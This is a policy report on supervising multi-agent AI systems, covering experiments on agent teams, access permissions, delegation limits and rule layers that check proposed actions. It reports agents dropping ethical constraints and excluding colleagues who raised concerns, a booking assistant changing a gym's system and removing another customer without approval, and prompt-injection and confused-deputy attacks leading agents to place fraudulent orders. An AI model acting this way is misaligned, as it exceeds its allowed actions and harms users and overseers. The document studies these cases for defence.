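Dividing a task among agents can also cause them to overlook a constraint that a single agent would have considered. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on 12 business tasks, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 for both. The teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. Human raters scored 74 of the consulting proposals without knowing which came from teams, and gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

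In the transcripts, managers left ethical constraints out of the subtasks they assigned. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, then ignored colleagues who raised concerns and left those colleagues off later emails. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared on the consulting tasks and one of the two software tasks but stayed the same on the other. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap.

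Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the cause and for remedies in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026). A fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which makes the models tested, supported the work. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager split the job into eight modules, one for each coder. The coders shared files but could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

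One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, meeting the 95% goal would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to favour one goal over the other. A second task, recommending news articles, posed a similar conflict between attracting views and avoiding misinformation.

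On the sepsis task, the team caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent, and the gap was largest, at 59 percentage points, with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with the other two. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's general ability therefore did not predict how well it would work in a team, and neither did its result on the other task.

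To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Once the researchers accounted for these behaviours, the average sepsis gap shrank from 24 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. They call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for bystanders failing to help because others are present. Keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work can also do damage, but in a team it can mean that nobody tests the result.

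The same behaviours accounted for less of the gap on the news task, only 16%. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so the analysis cannot prove that they caused the gap on either task.

Most of the remedies did not reliably close the gap. These included reviews of each module (by a dedicated agent, another coder or the manager), reviews focused on safety, making every coder responsible for safety, and requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. A group chat recovered 54 of the 59 points lost on the sepsis task with Mythos Preview but none with Opus 4.6.

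Results were best when the manager both wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work and gave one coder responsibility for the safety of the finished product, with authority to change any file. The table shows average gains over the ordinary team, in percentage points of the safety score.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
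| Safety document alone | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead alone | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, so it probably worked by making them more cautious in their own modules. The combination also did best with Opus 4.1 on a set of consulting tasks in which an ethics lead worked outside the normal chain of command.

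A single agent is a convenient benchmark, but a team that matches it isn't necessarily safe. The combination outscored the single agent on the sepsis task, but that isn't clearly an improvement, because a higher score there usually also means treating more patients at greater cost. All five models come from one company. A supervisor could reasonably encourage firms to appoint a safety lead, but the results vary too much between models and tasks for that to replace a test.

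### Testing the assembled system

A supervisor can require the firm to test the assembled system before using it and to hand over the results. The developer of the underlying model cannot do this testing because it doesn't know which agents the firm will connect. Goemans and colleagues make the related point that widespread use can produce collective capabilities that nobody could predict from the model. The European Commission's draft guidelines already treat AI systems with a combined purpose as one system, so it would be natural to test the retailer's two hiring agents together.

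Reid and colleagues recommend testing all the agents together in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no outside harm. The firm should set up the agents and their supporting infrastructure as it intends to use them, then run them for many rounds, because some failures take time to develop. It can start with few agents and a small range of actions, and add more as it gains confidence in its controls.

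For the hiring system, the retailer would send a set of test applications through both agents, with their current memories, and count the approvals for each group at the end. It would then repeat the test with changes such as these:

- **Models:** a newer version in one agent, or different models in the two agents.
- **Structure:** more agents, different roles, or different rules about which agents can exchange messages.
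- **Faults:** an agent that stops responding, a corrupted file, or two tools that return contradictory answers.

The main measure is whether the final result meets the goal set for the whole system. Averages can hide rare disasters, so the firm should also report the worst runs, as Srinivasan and colleagues did. When the firm deliberately introduces a fault, it should record whether the system contained the error, made it worse or recovered. The transcripts can show whether any agent checked the finished work and acted on what it found.

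No firm can test every combination. The main analysis of the sepsis task used 1,054 runs to compare six arrangements on five models, and every team ran on a single model. If each of the nine agents could run on any of the five models, there would be almost two million combinations (5⁹). Running each combination 30 times to allow for random variation would take about 59 million runs, without varying the memories, tools or messages.

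Some design choices may matter less than others, which would reduce the testing needed. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents, with different structures, roles and connections, and found that the ethics gap did not depend strongly on how a team was organised. The result covers only consulting, so it supports testing fewer structures in similar systems but does not establish a general rule.

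A workable requirement would have the firm test the configuration it plans to use, the changes it expects to make, and a few serious faults. The firm would repeat the test when it connected a new agent or replaced a model. Even then, Reid and colleagues warn that simplified tests differ greatly from real use, where agents adapt to one another and their connections change. The retailer should therefore keep counting approvals by group after launch.

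### How common these systems are

Few firms would need such a test today, because designed coordination between agents is still rare outside coding tools, according to 2026 consultations by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. They give no percentage and thank only ten people for advice on industry practice, so this is an informed impression, not a survey result.

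Most of the agents described in the consultations either helped employees with work that someone could review or did narrow jobs for customers under strict limits. Customer-service agents that hand over the entire conversation leave little room for a misunderstanding like the one in the Sydney booking. The consultations found no firm that had deliberately used explicit protocols to connect agents across several business functions. Most of the known startups that supply agents were also selling tightly limited ones.

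Coding tools are the most common kind of designed system, and they divide work much as the teams in *Aligning AI Teams* did, so the best experimental evidence covers them. Some projects are more ambitious, such as a trial by the Australian telecoms company Telstra in which agents detect network outages and move critical applications to working hardware.

Unplanned connections are harder to count. Employees' separate assistants may affect one another through a shared document, calendar or codebase, even if no one set out to build a multi-agent system. A supervisor that asks firms only about the systems they designed will miss these connections, so it should also ask which agents can read what other agents write.

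## Controlling what agents can reach

A list of which agents can read what other agents write is also the start of a list of permissions, and permissions are easier to check than behaviour. No test can show that the retailer's stock agent will never request a payment, but if the payment service refuses all its requests, the agent cannot send money, whatever its model outputs. This limit still holds if the model is replaced or the agent's memory fills with new notes.

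The hard parts are keeping access narrow when agents create other agents and making sure the documented limits are enforced.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the retailer adds a purchasing agent, which orders stock in euros from suppliers in continental Europe. The agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose authority it acts, is the head of purchasing. Lamps are running low, so the agent needs to check last month's lamp sales and then order 40 lamps at €30 each.

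The agent first proves its identity. The harness holds a cryptographic key, a secret number it uses to sign each message, and the sales database can verify the signature without having the key. The database then looks for the agent in a registry of the retailer's agents and refuses it if it isn't there. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security agencies from five countries recommend that every agent have its own keys or certificates and that firms periodically compare their registry with the agents actually running.

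Next, the agent presents its authority, usually as a digital pass called a token. Until noon, this token lets the agent read lamp sales and spend up to €2,000 on lamps on behalf of the head of purchasing. Many websites already issue tokens under a standard called OAuth 2.0, for example when someone lets a calendar app see part of an email account.

When the agent requests the sales figures, a program outside the model checks the request against the agent's identity, its token and the retailer's rules, and allows it. If the model then outputs a request for payroll records, the same program blocks it and sends the model only a notice of the refusal. Once the supplier has confirmed the order, the retailer's software cancels the token without waiting until noon.

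Limits on what an agent can reach have to be enforced outside the model. An instruction to leave payroll alone is only more text for the model to process, and the model may not follow it. Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises firms in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to block forbidden tools with access controls instead of relying on instructions to the agent. Nannini and colleagues similarly argue, based on the EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, that any technical standard for agents that use tools would have to address privileges in the design of the system. The requirement covers only high-risk systems, and the relevant standard was still a working draft in early 2026.

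How often the software checks an agent's authority matters as much as where the software sits. The five countries' agencies describe an invented firm whose customer-support agent receives broad access when it starts running and keeps relying on that first approval. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the firm bought from another supplier. Since nothing checks the agent's authority again, the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking authority at each request could have blocked the use of the account functions, and better separation between the agents could have blocked the move to billing and refunds.

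Current practice often falls short of this. *Back to the Future*, a paper by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly give agents their own passwords. Firms also give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who has a copy, and often leave those keys unprotected in settings files and logs. If the purchasing agent used the head of purchasing's password, the retailer's records would show that person ordering lamps even while on holiday.

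### Four permissions to keep apart

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. To apply it, the retailer has to treat reading data, writing to memory, spending money and contacting other agents as separate permissions, because an agent may need one without needing the others.

| Permission | What the purchasing agent needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
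| Read data | Sales and stock figures | Customer names, payroll |
| Write to memory | Its own notes on suppliers | Notes that the refunds agent uses |
| Spend money | Stock orders, up to a daily limit | Refunds, salary payments |
| Contact other agents | The stock agent | The hiring agents |

Firms tend to grant more than this because broad access is quicker to set up. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. In another example, a firm lets an agent that installs software patches write to any file on company devices. An insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider has no right to order that.

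Writing to memory can affect payments, though it looks like the mildest of the four. When the northern refunds agent stored its note about the courier, later claims became easier to win. If the purchasing agent could write to the same file, it could influence refunds without access to the payment service. The retailer should therefore treat permission to write to anything another agent reads as a form of control over that agent. IMDA recommends limiting shared memory and suggests that agents exchange messages in fixed formats, since free text can carry unintended instructions from one agent to another.

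Contact between different suppliers' agents also calls for care. The pharmaceutical company MSD buys software from several firms that build agents into their products. According to a case study in IMDA's framework, MSD confines each agent to its supplier's platform by default, because the suppliers may not have tested what happens when agents act across platforms.

The framework also describes how Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, narrowly limits what its payroll agent can spend. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and the most it may transfer. Salaries and bank details stay inside protected hardware, so the agent works with reference numbers instead. The hardware blocks any action the credential doesn't allow. The case study gives no figures for errors or blocked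 actions, so it doesn't show how well the design works.

### How authority should shrink when agents delegate

For example, a purchasing agent might be allowed to spend €2,000 a day. It creates five sub-agents, one for each supplier, and buys nothing itself. If each sub-agent inherits the limit, the system can spend €10,000 a day, and the payment service would not block the orders because no sub-agent would have exceeded its limit. If the five share one budget, the system can spend only €2,000.

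| Arrangement | Most the system can spend in a day |
|---|---|
| Each of five sub-agents inherits the limit | €10,000 |
| Each of the five creates five more, which inherit the limit and do the buying | €50,000 |
| Five sub-agents with fixed shares of €400 | €2,000 |
| Five sub-agents with one shared budget | €2,000 |

Fixed shares are simple to enforce, but they leave money unspent. A sub-agent that needs €600 of shades has to stop at €400 even if the other four have bought nothing.

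A shared budget avoids this, but it needs a program that keeps the balance and handles requests one at a time. If €500 is left and two sub-agents check the balance at the same moment, then each orders €400 of stock, the system overspends by €300. Each sub-agent therefore has to reserve the money before it orders. The first reservation leaves €100, so the program refuses the second.

The budget should also belong to the principal. Replacing agents frequently is good security practice, but it lets the system get around a spending limit that resets with each new agent. If the purchasing agent replaced all five sub-agents every hour and gave each replacement its own €2,000, the system could spend €240,000 in a day. If the budget were held in the name of the head of purchasing, the limit would stay at €2,000 however many agents were created.

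IMDA's framework has a rule of thumb that people should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than their own. For spending limits, this works only if someone applies the rule to the agents' combined limit. If the head of purchasing can spend €2,000 a day, five sub-agents with the same limit would each satisfy the rule when checked separately, but together they could spend €10,000 a day.

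Permissions that can't be divided like money can still be narrowed. A sub-agent that compares prices needs to read suppliers' catalogues but doesn't need a budget. The retailer can give each sub-agent only the permissions its task requires, and none that its parent lacks, so that authority never widens as it is passed down. The five countries' agencies would prohibit unapproved delegation unless it has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. IMDA goes further and suggests that authority should generally not be transferable. It also acknowledges that current identity systems don't work well when agents create sub-agents that create more of their own. Engineers are working on this problem, and NIST points to a proposed standard called Transaction Tokens, which would carry the original authority along the chain and help narrow it at each step.

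Access can also widen by accident when a party with less authority gives orders to one with more. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The joint guidance describes a hypothetical firm that gives its procurement agent broad access to finances, email and contracts, and whose other agents come to trust its actions. An attacker takes control of a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action. To prevent this, the retailer would check the authority of whoever started a request as well as that of the agent passing it on. A stock agent with no right to spend could then not get the purchasing agent to buy something for it.

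### What official texts ask for and whether they bind

Singapore's framework came first. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a notice from the country's digital ministry, announced it on 22 January 2026 as guidance for organisations, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Under the framework, each agent should have a unique identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and a central system should issue and track these identities. Permissions should be narrow and limited to a set time or session. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

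The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners followed on 1 May. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, lists six authoring agencies from the Five Eyes countries: Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance takes a more restrictive approach than Singapore, telling organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A payroll agent like Terminal 3's would be hard to fit within that advice, however narrow its credential, because it handles salaries and moves money. The guidance is also non-binding, and its disclaimer says the material is general and should not be relied on as legal advice.

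The US work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, proposed a project on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper consists largely of questions, including how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. This is close to the central difficulty of limiting what agents can reach. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference session on next steps.

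NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which runs the project, has published a summary of those comments and is still collecting views on what the project should cover. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". The NCCoE plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples, not a rule. The first phase excludes agents from untrusted sources outside the firm, such as the shopping agents that consumers have begun to send to retailers.

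NIST is separately preparing sets of security controls for AI systems, also as guidelines, and its proposed list treats single agents and multi-agent systems as different cases.

### What a supervisor could license, cap, inspect or revoke

None of these texts gives a supervisor power to enforce limits on access. To make limits binding, a government would have to pass a law or use its existing powers over particular industries, such as banking. The guidance could still supply much of the content of those rules, because requirements like a separate key for every agent are specific enough for an inspector to check.

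A licence makes most sense for a connection with serious consequences, such as access to a payment network or to hospital records. The supervisor would approve the connection and the conditions on it, whichever model the firm used. Licensing every purchasing agent would bring in more applications from shops than the supervisor could handle. A law would therefore need a threshold, perhaps based on the amount an agent can move in a day or the number of people whose records it can read.

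Caps can cover small firms without individual approval. A rule could limit how much a principal's agents may spend in total, the number of sub-agents, how many times they may delegate, and how long a credential may last. The bank is often the best place to enforce a spending cap. If the retailer gives its agents a separate account that holds €2,000 and cannot be overdrawn, a bug in the retailer's own budget program cannot push their spending above €2,000 that day.

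An inspector doesn't need to understand how the model works. They could pick ten running agents and look for them in the registry, then pick ten recent orders and trace the authority for each back to a person. The firm can't easily dispute that an agent is missing from the registry or that an order's authority can't be traced. This is an advantage over testing for bias or drift, where random variation makes the results harder to interpret.

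The supervisor could also order a firm to withdraw a permission, and check in advance that the firm can do so. Some services accept a token until it expires without checking with the issuer that it is still valid, so a one-hour token might work for up to an hour after the retailer cancels it. In a drill, the retailer would cancel the purchasing agent's authority and record when the last sub-agent lost access. The drill should include any sub-agents that the purchasing agent created that morning, since these are the easiest to miss. Withdrawing access does not undo what an agent has already done, so the retailer would still have to pay for lamps the agent had ordered.

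All this assumes that one firm controls every agent. Reid and colleagues stress that a firm loses the ability to apply controls as its agents start dealing with other organisations' agents, and proving identity between firms requires shared rules.

### When every permission is valid

Two permissions that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose the purchasing agent can email suppliers but cannot read customer records, while the refunds agent can read customer records but cannot contact anyone outside the firm. Both use a shared file on delivery problems. If the refunds agent notes a customer's name and address there next to a complaint about a lamp, and the purchasing agent copies the note into an email to the manufacturer, the customer's details leave the firm without either agent exceeding its permissions.

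Checking permissions one at a time will never find this, and the number of combinations rises quickly. A system with 20 permissions has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which engineers map how untrusted data could travel through the system. The retailer could use the same map to trace how customer data could leave, which would reveal that the shared file connects the two agents. The map would help less with information that becomes sensitive only when an agent combines several pieces. Booth and colleagues list how to handle such combined data among their open questions.

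An attacker can manipulate even an agent with a single narrow permission by hiding instructions in a document it reads. This attack, called prompt injection, works because language models process instructions and information as the same kind of input. A fraudulent supplier could plant text in a catalogue that leads the purchasing agent to order €1,900 of worthless lamps. The order would pass every access check because the agent's identity is genuine, its authority is valid and the amount is under the limit.

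The limit still matters because it caps the loss. With a shared budget, the fraud can cost the retailer at most €2,000 a day, but with inherited limits it could cost €10,000. To stop the order itself, the retailer would need conditions on actions the agent is already allowed to take, such as a list of approved suppliers.

An agent can misuse its access even when no attacker is involved. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved these actions, and the assistant could not reverse them. The agency treats this as a case of an agent reaching its goal in an unintended way. The gym's access controls also failed, because its system accepted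 changes that no customer should have been able to make. The user could hardly have prevented this by adjusting the assistant's settings, so the services that agents use need their own limits.

### What narrow access costs

An agent with little access is often not much use. Stability Solutions, a company in the United States and Singapore featured in IMDA's framework, runs 26 internal agents and gives them as much company information as it can. When its engineers plan an upgrade, the system can warn them that the upgrade would disrupt a marketing campaign. An agent confined to engineering files would not know about the campaign. But the company gives the agent that answers questions from the public a selected set of data, and employees vet messages from outsiders before the agent receives them. Varying access according to who can send text to an agent seems a sensible compromise, although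 any internal agent that reads outside email would need similar protection.

Nobody can list in advance every file a coding agent will need. When the agent reaches a file it isn't allowed to open, the firm can let the task fail, widen the agent's access or have a person approve each request. If requests are frequent, people begin to approve them without reading them. Limits that slow work too much may also lead employees to share their passwords with agents. NIST expects consumers to do this unless the secure method is also the easy one, and there is little reason to think office workers are different.

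Narrow access can make a group of agents less safe. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams did best when one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole product and could change any file. Strict least privilege would have denied that coder access to most of those files. The retailer might combine broad responsibility with limited access by letting a safety lead read everything and make changes in an isolated copy, which a separate check would examine before release. The researchers did not test this arrangement, so it is uncertain how much of the benefit would remain.

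### When the boundary is not there

Even a well-designed limit fails if someone sets it up wrongly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list misconfiguration among the causes of excessive access, and warn that incomplete or outdated lists of permitted resources can have the same effect. Suppose the retailer tests a new version of the purchasing agent in a sandbox, but whoever set up the sandbox copied the live settings and forgot to replace the address and key of the payment service. Each test order is then a real order, even though the agent's instructions describe everything as a simulation.

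The retailer set up the sandbox so that it would not have to depend on the model's caution, although a more cautious model might stop when the suppliers' confirmations look real. A separate bank account holding €2,000 would still cap the loss that day, because the bank's limit does not depend on the sandbox settings.

The retailer could cut the sandbox off from every outside network. That is crude, but easier to verify than a long list of permitted sites. The purchasing agent in daily use cannot be fully cut off, because it has to reach suppliers.

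The retailer can instead test the boundary from the inside by attempting forbidden actions before deployment and confirming that they fail. IMDA recommends this in a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents that came with few security controls. A test program with the purchasing agent's credentials would try to read payroll records, contact a site not on the list and spend €2,001. The retailer would repeat the test whenever it changed the network, the tools or the permissions, and a supervisor could ask for the dated results or watch a test.

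Such a test covers only the routes somebody thinks to try. NIST warns that even an agent with strict limits may exploit a software flaw or find forgotten credentials that give it more access. The retailer therefore also has to search for and cancel old keys, including those unrelated to its agents. The five countries' agencies recommend several overlapping controls so that one mistake does not give an agent access to everything. These controls should be separate in practice. If one settings file controls both the network block and the list of permitted sites, a single wrong entry can disable both.

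## Controlling how agents decide

An agent's permissions may allow a bad order or refund, such as the fraudulent order for €1,900 of lamps. To stop such transactions, the retailer has to control the decision logic, meaning the goals, rules, thresholds and order of steps that determine which action the system takes.

### Explaining a decision and limiting it

A supervisor could ask the refunds agent why it paid a claim, but a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it decided, as Mohammadi (2026) notes in *trajectory-judge*. Researchers can also study a model's internal calculations, though they would have to repeat much of that work whenever the supplier replaced the model.

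The retailer can instead set fixed conditions that every action must meet, without controlling how the model reasons. It can block a £6,000 refund for a £60 lamp without knowing why the model proposed it. Explanations still help people work out what went wrong, and a rejected job applicant has good reason to want one. But explanations come after the decision, so they can't rule out an outcome in advance as a fixed condition can.

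Like limits on access, these conditions have to be enforced outside the model. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules written into a model's instructions "Pretty Please" requests. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) gave agents written rules and counted the runs that broke a rule ordinary code could have enforced. Between 20% and 78% of runs did, and the rate was highest when a simulated user tried to talk the agent into a violation. On airline bookings, the rate fell from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with the newer GPT-5. Current models may well do better, but even a 1% rate would mean 100 violations in 10,000 refunds.

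### A refund passes through the rule layer

A rule layer is ordinary software outside the model that permits, refuses or escalates each action an agent proposes. To escalate is to pass the decision to a person. Suppose a customer reports that a £60 lamp arrived broken. The refunds agent proposes a £60 refund and attaches its evidence: the order number, the reason and a photograph. The rule layer runs these checks from the top and stops at the first one that applies:

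```
total = proposed refund + earlier refunds on this order

1. if the order is not this customer's:      REFUSE
2. if no eligibility check is on record:     REFUSE
3. if total > price the customer paid:       REFUSE
4. if the return period has ended:           ESCALATE
5. if total > £100:                          ESCALATE
6. if damage is claimed and no photo exists: ESCALATE
7. otherwise:                                PERMIT
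```

The £60 refund reaches line 7 and goes through. If the model misplaces the decimal point and proposes £6,000, line 3 blocks it. A £240 refund for a broken chandelier goes to an employee under line 5. The order of the checks matters because if line 5 came before line 3, the £6,000 mistake would go to an employee, who might approve it in a hurry.

The software has to look up the price itself, because a check that relies on the agent's figure only confirms that the agent is consistent. *NOMOS* (2026), a design for such a layer, accepts facts only from real tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's claims. For refunds, the user's messages also need care because customers can lie. The software can confirm that a photograph exists, but not whether it shows a broken lamp.

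An inspector should check the last line of this list first. It is PERMIT, so any situation nobody thought of results in a payment. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a rule that denies an action always overrides one that allows it, and a default applies when no rule fits. For large payments, it is safer to list the cases that may go through and escalate by default.

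Someone must also translate the company's written policy into code. *Think Before You Act* (2026) has a language model turn a customer-service policy into yes/no questions about each proposed action, then write one true-or-false expression per tool that combines the answers. A supervisor could compare those questions with the original policy, but a mistranslation would still weaken the scheme. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the policy captures what its owner intended and the facts supplied to it are true.

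The evidence so far suggests that a strict rule layer does not stop agents from finishing their work. When Palumbo and colleagues added one to simulated retail tasks, the average success rate of three leading models rose from 86.3% to 87.4%. On airline tasks it rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one of the three models did slightly worse. Hong and colleagues also found no loss, and suggest that an agent which receives a clear refusal can try a permitted route instead of finishing with the wrong result. The checks typically took under a millisecond in Palumbo and colleagues' tests, while *NOMOS* reports that using a language model to verify actions added 74% to the running time of its simulations.

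### Goals, steps and the power to change them

The seven lines are only part of the retailer's decision logic. It also includes other settings that a supervisor can inspect or order the retailer to freeze (keep unchanged until somebody approves a new version).

| Part of the decision logic | Example | What an inspector can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | "Resolve complaints" or "reduce refund costs" | Read the dated instructions of each agent |
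| Order of steps | Eligibility check before payment | Attempt a payment without the check |
| Authority between agents | No agent may reverse a refusal by the rule layer | Have one agent try to overrule it |
| Power to change rules | One employee proposes, another approves | Trace recent changes to named people |

The goal is easy to overlook because it is only a sentence in the agent's instructions. If the retailer changed it from resolving complaints to reducing refund costs, the agent could propose fewer refunds even though all seven rules stayed the same. Software cannot enforce the intent behind a goal, but a supervisor can require the retailer to record each version of the goal and repeat its standard test claims whenever the goal changes.

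Software can enforce the order of steps if each step leaves a record. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) tests a policy that requires an agent to open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension and then offer a service credit before paying a refund. Without a software guard, a single agent paid too early in 9 of 30 trials and a team of specialist agents in 18. With the guard, neither a single agent nor the researchers' own product, Skilder, paid early. The guard raised the single agent's overall success from 20 trials to 27, but Skilder's fell from 25 to 24 because some models did not recover after a refusal. Skilder's makers ran these tests on a simulated system, so the results mainly show that the mechanism works. A guard like this cannot easily control the order of an agent's questions, which Hong and colleagues class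 as unsuited to fixed code.

A rule layer can also enforce authority between agents. Palumbo and colleagues tested a team of agents that looked up drug labels. A supervising agent had to approve each new session before it could query the database. Without enforcement, agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. The rule layer blocked every such query, and the team still answered all 15 questions correctly, though each trial took about eight seconds longer.

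The power to change rules matters more than any single rule, because whoever holds it can remove any of them. No agent should have that power. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose that banks keep their rules as a versioned set, with named owners, exceptions, escalation rules and a procedure for amendments. At the retailer, an employee who wants to raise the £100 limit to £500 would propose the change, and someone else would have to approve it. Before deciding, the approver could run last month's 10,000 refunds through the new version and see how many would no longer reach a person. *POLAR* (2026), another design for a decision layer, includes a mode that logs its verdicts without enforcing them, so the retailer could test the new rule on live cases.

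A supervisor investigating a run of bad refunds could order a freeze on the agents' rules so that the evidence doesn't change during the investigation. The order should allow urgent security repairs. It should also cover the agents' instructions and models, since a change to either could alter the refunds even if the rules stayed the same.

### Moving oversight to the orchestration layer

Much of the decision logic is in the orchestrator. Hacker and Holweg (2026) argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that agents which plan and act across many outside systems require "a fundamental shift in oversight toward the orchestration layer", where interactions between agents create new risks of misalignment.

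Hacker and Holweg describe orchestration as including handing out tasks, keeping the shared memory, settling conflicts between agents, arranging reviews, pausing for human approval, sending easy jobs to cheaper models and retrying failed steps. Many of these involve choices that a supervisor could inspect. For example, the retailer might send all claims under £20 to a weaker model, which would matter a great deal to customers with small claims.

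They also identify a gap in EU law. An orchestrating agent can spread a mistake to every agent it directs, but the AI Act's duties on systemic risk generally don't apply to the firm that built it. The orchestrator normally counts as an AI system, while those duties fall on the provider of the underlying model, if that model is powerful enough to trigger them. In the experiments with agent teams, manager agents dropped ethical constraints when they divided up the work, which supports the concern.

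However, the paper's own proposals do not make the shift. Hacker and Holweg consider a new legal category for widely used general-purpose agents, including orchestrators, but conclude that there is "no major urgency" for reform. They reason that most of the risk comes from the model, that other laws cover part of the rest, and that another layer of duties would burden small firms. Three of their six proposals would adjust the AI Act's rules on human oversight, who counts as a provider, and information from model developers. The other three concern contracts, and none of the six creates duties for orchestration as such.

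Hacker and Holweg propose a statutory list of transactions that agents may not conclude, or may conclude only with extra safeguards. Examples include selling a company's core assets and making commitments above a set value, perhaps €1 million. A rule layer could enforce much of this list directly.

Relying on the orchestrator is also difficult in practice. The orchestrator is often a language model itself, so reading its instructions does not show how it will divide the next task. Agents can also affect one another through shared files, without going through the orchestrator. When agents belong to different firms, they may have no common orchestrator to inspect.

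The argument is therefore right that supervisors should inspect the orchestrator's goals, routing and approval settings, but it is incomplete about enforcement. Binding checks should run immediately before an action takes effect. A check on refunds, for example, belongs in front of the payment service, because every refund has to go through that service, whichever agent proposed it.

### The precedent of automated trading

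Securities regulators already work this way. They require checks on an algorithm's order to buy a share before it reaches the exchange, so they do not need to know why the algorithm generated the order.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. A broker with access to an exchange must have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier orders. The broker must generally keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so that customers cannot loosen them. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

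The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 goes into more detail. Trading firms must reject orders outside set price ranges and cap the value and volume of each order, as well as the number of messages they send to the exchange. They must test an algorithm away from the live market before using it, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its launch and any substantial update. The firm then introduces it under preset limits. Staff may override a block on an order only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. US rules are less specific about testing, although FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, published guidance on it in 2015.

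These controls fail if nobody connects them properly. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its staff failed to install new code on one of eight servers, which then sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. The SEC found that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not linked it to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. This is another reason for a supervisor of AI agents to watch a forbidden action fail. (Halting trading across a whole market is a different power, which acts on many firms at once.)

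The comparison with share trading works well for refunds and purchases, which, like share orders, have an amount, a recipient and a record to check them against. It works badly for an instruction such as "sort out this customer's complaint", because an apology has no equivalent of a recent market price. A trading firm can also test its algorithm on last year's prices, but last year's conversations are a poor test for an agent because customers would have replied differently to different messages.

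What an agent writes can cause harm. Hacker and Holweg report that a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information about bereavement fares. A limit on payments would not have prevented that. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of safety tests for agents and found only five with checkable rules for the agent's behaviour across tasks, and all five were for agents with a narrow job. Pre-trade controls are thus a good model for controlling the point where an agent moves money, but a much weaker one for controlling everything it writes beforehand.

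### A second agent as checker

Accountants have long separated duties so that the employee who requests a payment cannot also approve it. The retailer could copy this by having one agent propose refunds and another check them. The check is less useful if both agents make the same mistakes, as is also true of agents that vote on an answer.

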